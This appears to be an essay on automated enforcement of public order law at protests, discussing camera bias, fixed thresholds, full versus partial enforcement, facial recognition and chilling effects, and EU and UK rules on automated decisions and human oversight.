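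Automatic enforcement can treat people unequally if the cameras monitor some groups more than others. Hildebrandt warns that monitoring may concentrate on black people, people with criminal records or people with particular political opinions, even if nobody intends it. These groups may then face more charges than their share of the offences would justify.

Suppose people commit 200 breaches of the same by-law in each of two districts. The breaches are spread evenly, but cameras cover 80% of the streets in one district and 20% in the other. Software that detects every breach on camera, with no false alarms and no information about anyone's race, records 160 breaches in the first district and 40 in the second. If the council then puts new cameras where it has recorded the most breaches, the gap grows.

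Thresholds can have a similar effect. A noise limit might rule out a march with drums but allow one with hymns, even if the neighbours find both equally annoying. Whoever set the limit may never have considered either kind of march.

These choices are easier to investigate than an officer's state of mind. Anyone with a map can count the cameras in each district, and a tester can play recordings of drums and hymns to the noise detector. That is a good reason to prefer software in some cases, but only if the agency publishes its settings and keeps records. *The Automated Administrative State* notes that people struggled to challenge automated benefits decisions because the systems had no audit trails showing how the decisions were made.

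### Some areas suit automation better

In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, Surden (2011) argues that how determinate law is, by which he means predictable within limits, varies with the choices open to officials. He therefore sees little sense in asking whether law in general is determinate. Officials may be able to choose which laws apply, how to read them and whether to make an exception. The more choices they have, the harder the result is to predict.

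American income tax leaves relatively few such choices in ordinary cases. Officials work from a known set of statutes and regulations and rarely depart from it, so software can calculate most people's tax. Surden finds it hard to imagine a computer satisfactorily deciding most disputes about free speech. Even a speed limit is only relatively determinate. He notes that New York has a companion rule under which a driver who stays below the limit may still be breaking the law.

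In public order law, whether a march was still on the road after a four o'clock deadline is a fairly determinate question that software could help to answer, but whether the disruption was "serious" is much less determinate. A police force that automates the first question has no reason to automate the second just because both appear in the same report.

Surden doesn't put it this way, but if determinacy depends partly on officials' restraint, as his argument suggests, a police force could make "serious disruption" more determinate by always following its software. Organisers could then predict the result even if the software applied a threshold that Parliament had never approved.

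### When every breach counts

Legislators often write laws on the assumption that the police will enforce only some of them. In an experiment by Hartzog and colleagues, a driver could have received more than 500 tickets on an hour-long commute. The route had at most two police cars on any day, and often none. Automatic enforcement would have made the law far harsher without any change to the speed limit.

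If a breach carries a fine of 100 euros and the police catch one in 200, the average penalty per breach is 50 cents. If software catches every breach, the average rises to 100 euros. The legislature would have to cut the fine to 50 cents to keep the average the same as before.

A protest can produce many breaches at once. If police ordered 2,000 marchers to finish by four o'clock and all were still walking at five past, officers would probably hurry them along. Software could instead record 2,000 breaches and, if the law allowed it, start issuing penalties.

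One answer is that a legislature should repeal any law it would not want fully enforced. Until it does, partial enforcement lets the police choose whom to enforce the law against, and they may choose unfairly. This is a strong argument against treating leniency as harmless. On this view, the legislature should reduce the penalties or write a tolerance into the law before automated enforcement begins. Red-light cameras often have such a tolerance, a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

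Hartzog and colleagues would deliberately keep some inefficiency in enforcement. If a police force automates surveillance, they think people should analyse what it finds. If it automates the analysis, people should review the result, and if it automates the penalty, people should hear appeals. A person can then notice, for example, that a driver was rushing a patient to hospital. But inefficiency is a rather crude way to limit the number of penalties, because a shortage of staff spares people more or less at random. A written tolerance is fairer for foreseeable cases, and human review is more useful for the rest.

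Full enforcement of a standard might even reduce compliance. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) models what people learn when a state doesn't enforce its laws. If the law is a rule, people can tell fairly clearly that the state lacks the means to enforce it, and they break it to some extent. This is harder to tell with a standard, so they may obey it anyway. A police force that defines "prolonged" as forty minutes gives up this uncertainty and lets organisers plan right up to the limit.

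### Protest under constant watch

Protesters can use the gap between written law and ordinary practice. *Uncivil Obedience* describes protesters in California who kept strictly to the speed limit, which was defiant because other drivers didn't. More often, protesters break a law, for example by sitting down in a road, and rely on the authorities to tolerate it for a while.

Hartzog and colleagues go too far in fearing that perfect surveillance and enforcement would make justified civil disobedience impossible. They mention Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, but protesters of this kind have often accepted arrest, and King wrote one of his best-known defences of lawbreaking in a jail in Birmingham, Alabama. A camera that identifies everyone who sits in the road doesn't prevent the protest, though heavy fines might stop people from repeating it.

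A gate that locks before protesters reach the road takes away their chance to disobey and later persuade a court that they were right. Casey and Niblett describe a similar danger in their own scheme, in a passage that Eliot quotes. The system could switch off a doctor's surgical equipment instead of telling her that an operation would be negligent. She could then no longer operate anyway and defend her decision in court.

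Officers who can choose to tolerate a breach may favour causes they like, and residents can fairly object that they never agreed to put up with a blockade. These are good reasons for clear policies on when to tolerate a breach, but they don't justify making every breach impossible.

Surveillance may also deter people who intend to obey the law. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a man had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of him online, apparently used facial recognition to identify and locate him, and arrested him days later. He had been peaceful, but a Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of his rights to free expression and private life, and warned that using facial recognition in this way could deter others from protesting.

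The evidence on how many people stay away is limited. In a survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel's 2019 report on live facial recognition, 38% of 16- to 24-year-olds said they would avoid events where the police used it. People don't always do what they say they will, and the question wasn't only about protests. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) measured behaviour and found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This is better evidence that surveillance can discourage lawful conduct, but reading at home is quite different from joining a march.

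Neither source measured attendance at protests or tested software that counts a crowd without identifying anyone. Such software should worry marchers less if they know that the cameras only count people, but these cameras look much like ones that recognise individuals.

Some people will cover their faces to be safe. Hartzog and colleagues argue that the law should sometimes explicitly allow such countermeasures. The UK's 2026 offence of concealing one's identity takes the opposite approach where it applies.

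### Reasons and a chance to answer

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) argues that a responsible person must put the reasons for a legal decision into words. He considers a red-light camera that takes the fine straight from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. No official's bias affects the fine, but he points out that the system has only moved responsibility from officials to programmers. If nobody has to answer for the programmers' choices, the driver is worse off than before. Pasquale writes about civil practice rather than criminal law, and he accepts a chatbot issuing fishing licences, but his argument seems stronger where the state uses force.

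Hildebrandt explains why people can contest written law. A legislature enacts a text, an official interprets it, and the person affected can ask an independent court to interpret it differently. Code combines these steps, because the programmer chooses one interpretation and the program applies it immediately. A court can still overrule the result unless the legislature has restricted appeals, which Hildebrandt thinks it might do if automated decisions led to too many.

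She also points out that explaining software is different from justifying a decision. "The closure lasted 41 minutes and the threshold is 40" explains why a program flagged a march. A justification would have to show why the law allowed the police to restrict that march and, to meet the proportionality requirement, why a less intrusive measure would not have been enough.

People don't always give good reasons either. A tired officer may give none, and a driver with a small parking fine may be content with a photograph and an address for appeals. An appeal works well for a fine because the council can refund it, but it works badly for a march. A court that rules for the organisers in November can't restore the route of a march held in September, so they need a chance to object before the police act, or at least while the officer can still change the decision.

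An alert about a crowded street needs little justification if the officer responds by opening another street. When the software recommends an action, the officer needs enough information to reject the recommendation and to defend the decision without citing the software. A person subjected to a coercive act should get reasons they can understand and access to someone with the power to reverse it.

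### What current law permits

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A recommendation can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person formally makes the final decision.

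The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, generally covers police work against crime and threats to public security, and its preamble expressly mentions police activities at demonstrations and riots. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, require further safeguards. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data.

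Both laws leave room for argument about what counts as human involvement. Hildebrandt asks whether a decision is still automated if the person who signs it doesn't understand the output or has no power to depart from it. Having an official routinely click "confirm" might not count as human involvement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them shortly before. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes some police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence and the risk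 that someone will offend. It does not include counting a crowd, so these duties will probably not apply to software that only sends density alerts, even after 2027.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general restriction on significant automated decisions, meaning those with no "meaningful human involvement", with permission to make them, subject to safeguards. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act made similar changes for the police, who can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as public security if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For a decision about a march, that could easily be after the march has ended.

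The police still face stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. They need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. Footage of someone at a political march may well reveal their political opinions, so these limits could often apply to protests.

Data protection law doesn't give the police any new powers over a march. A program can supply evidence, but the power to impose conditions still belongs to the senior officer.
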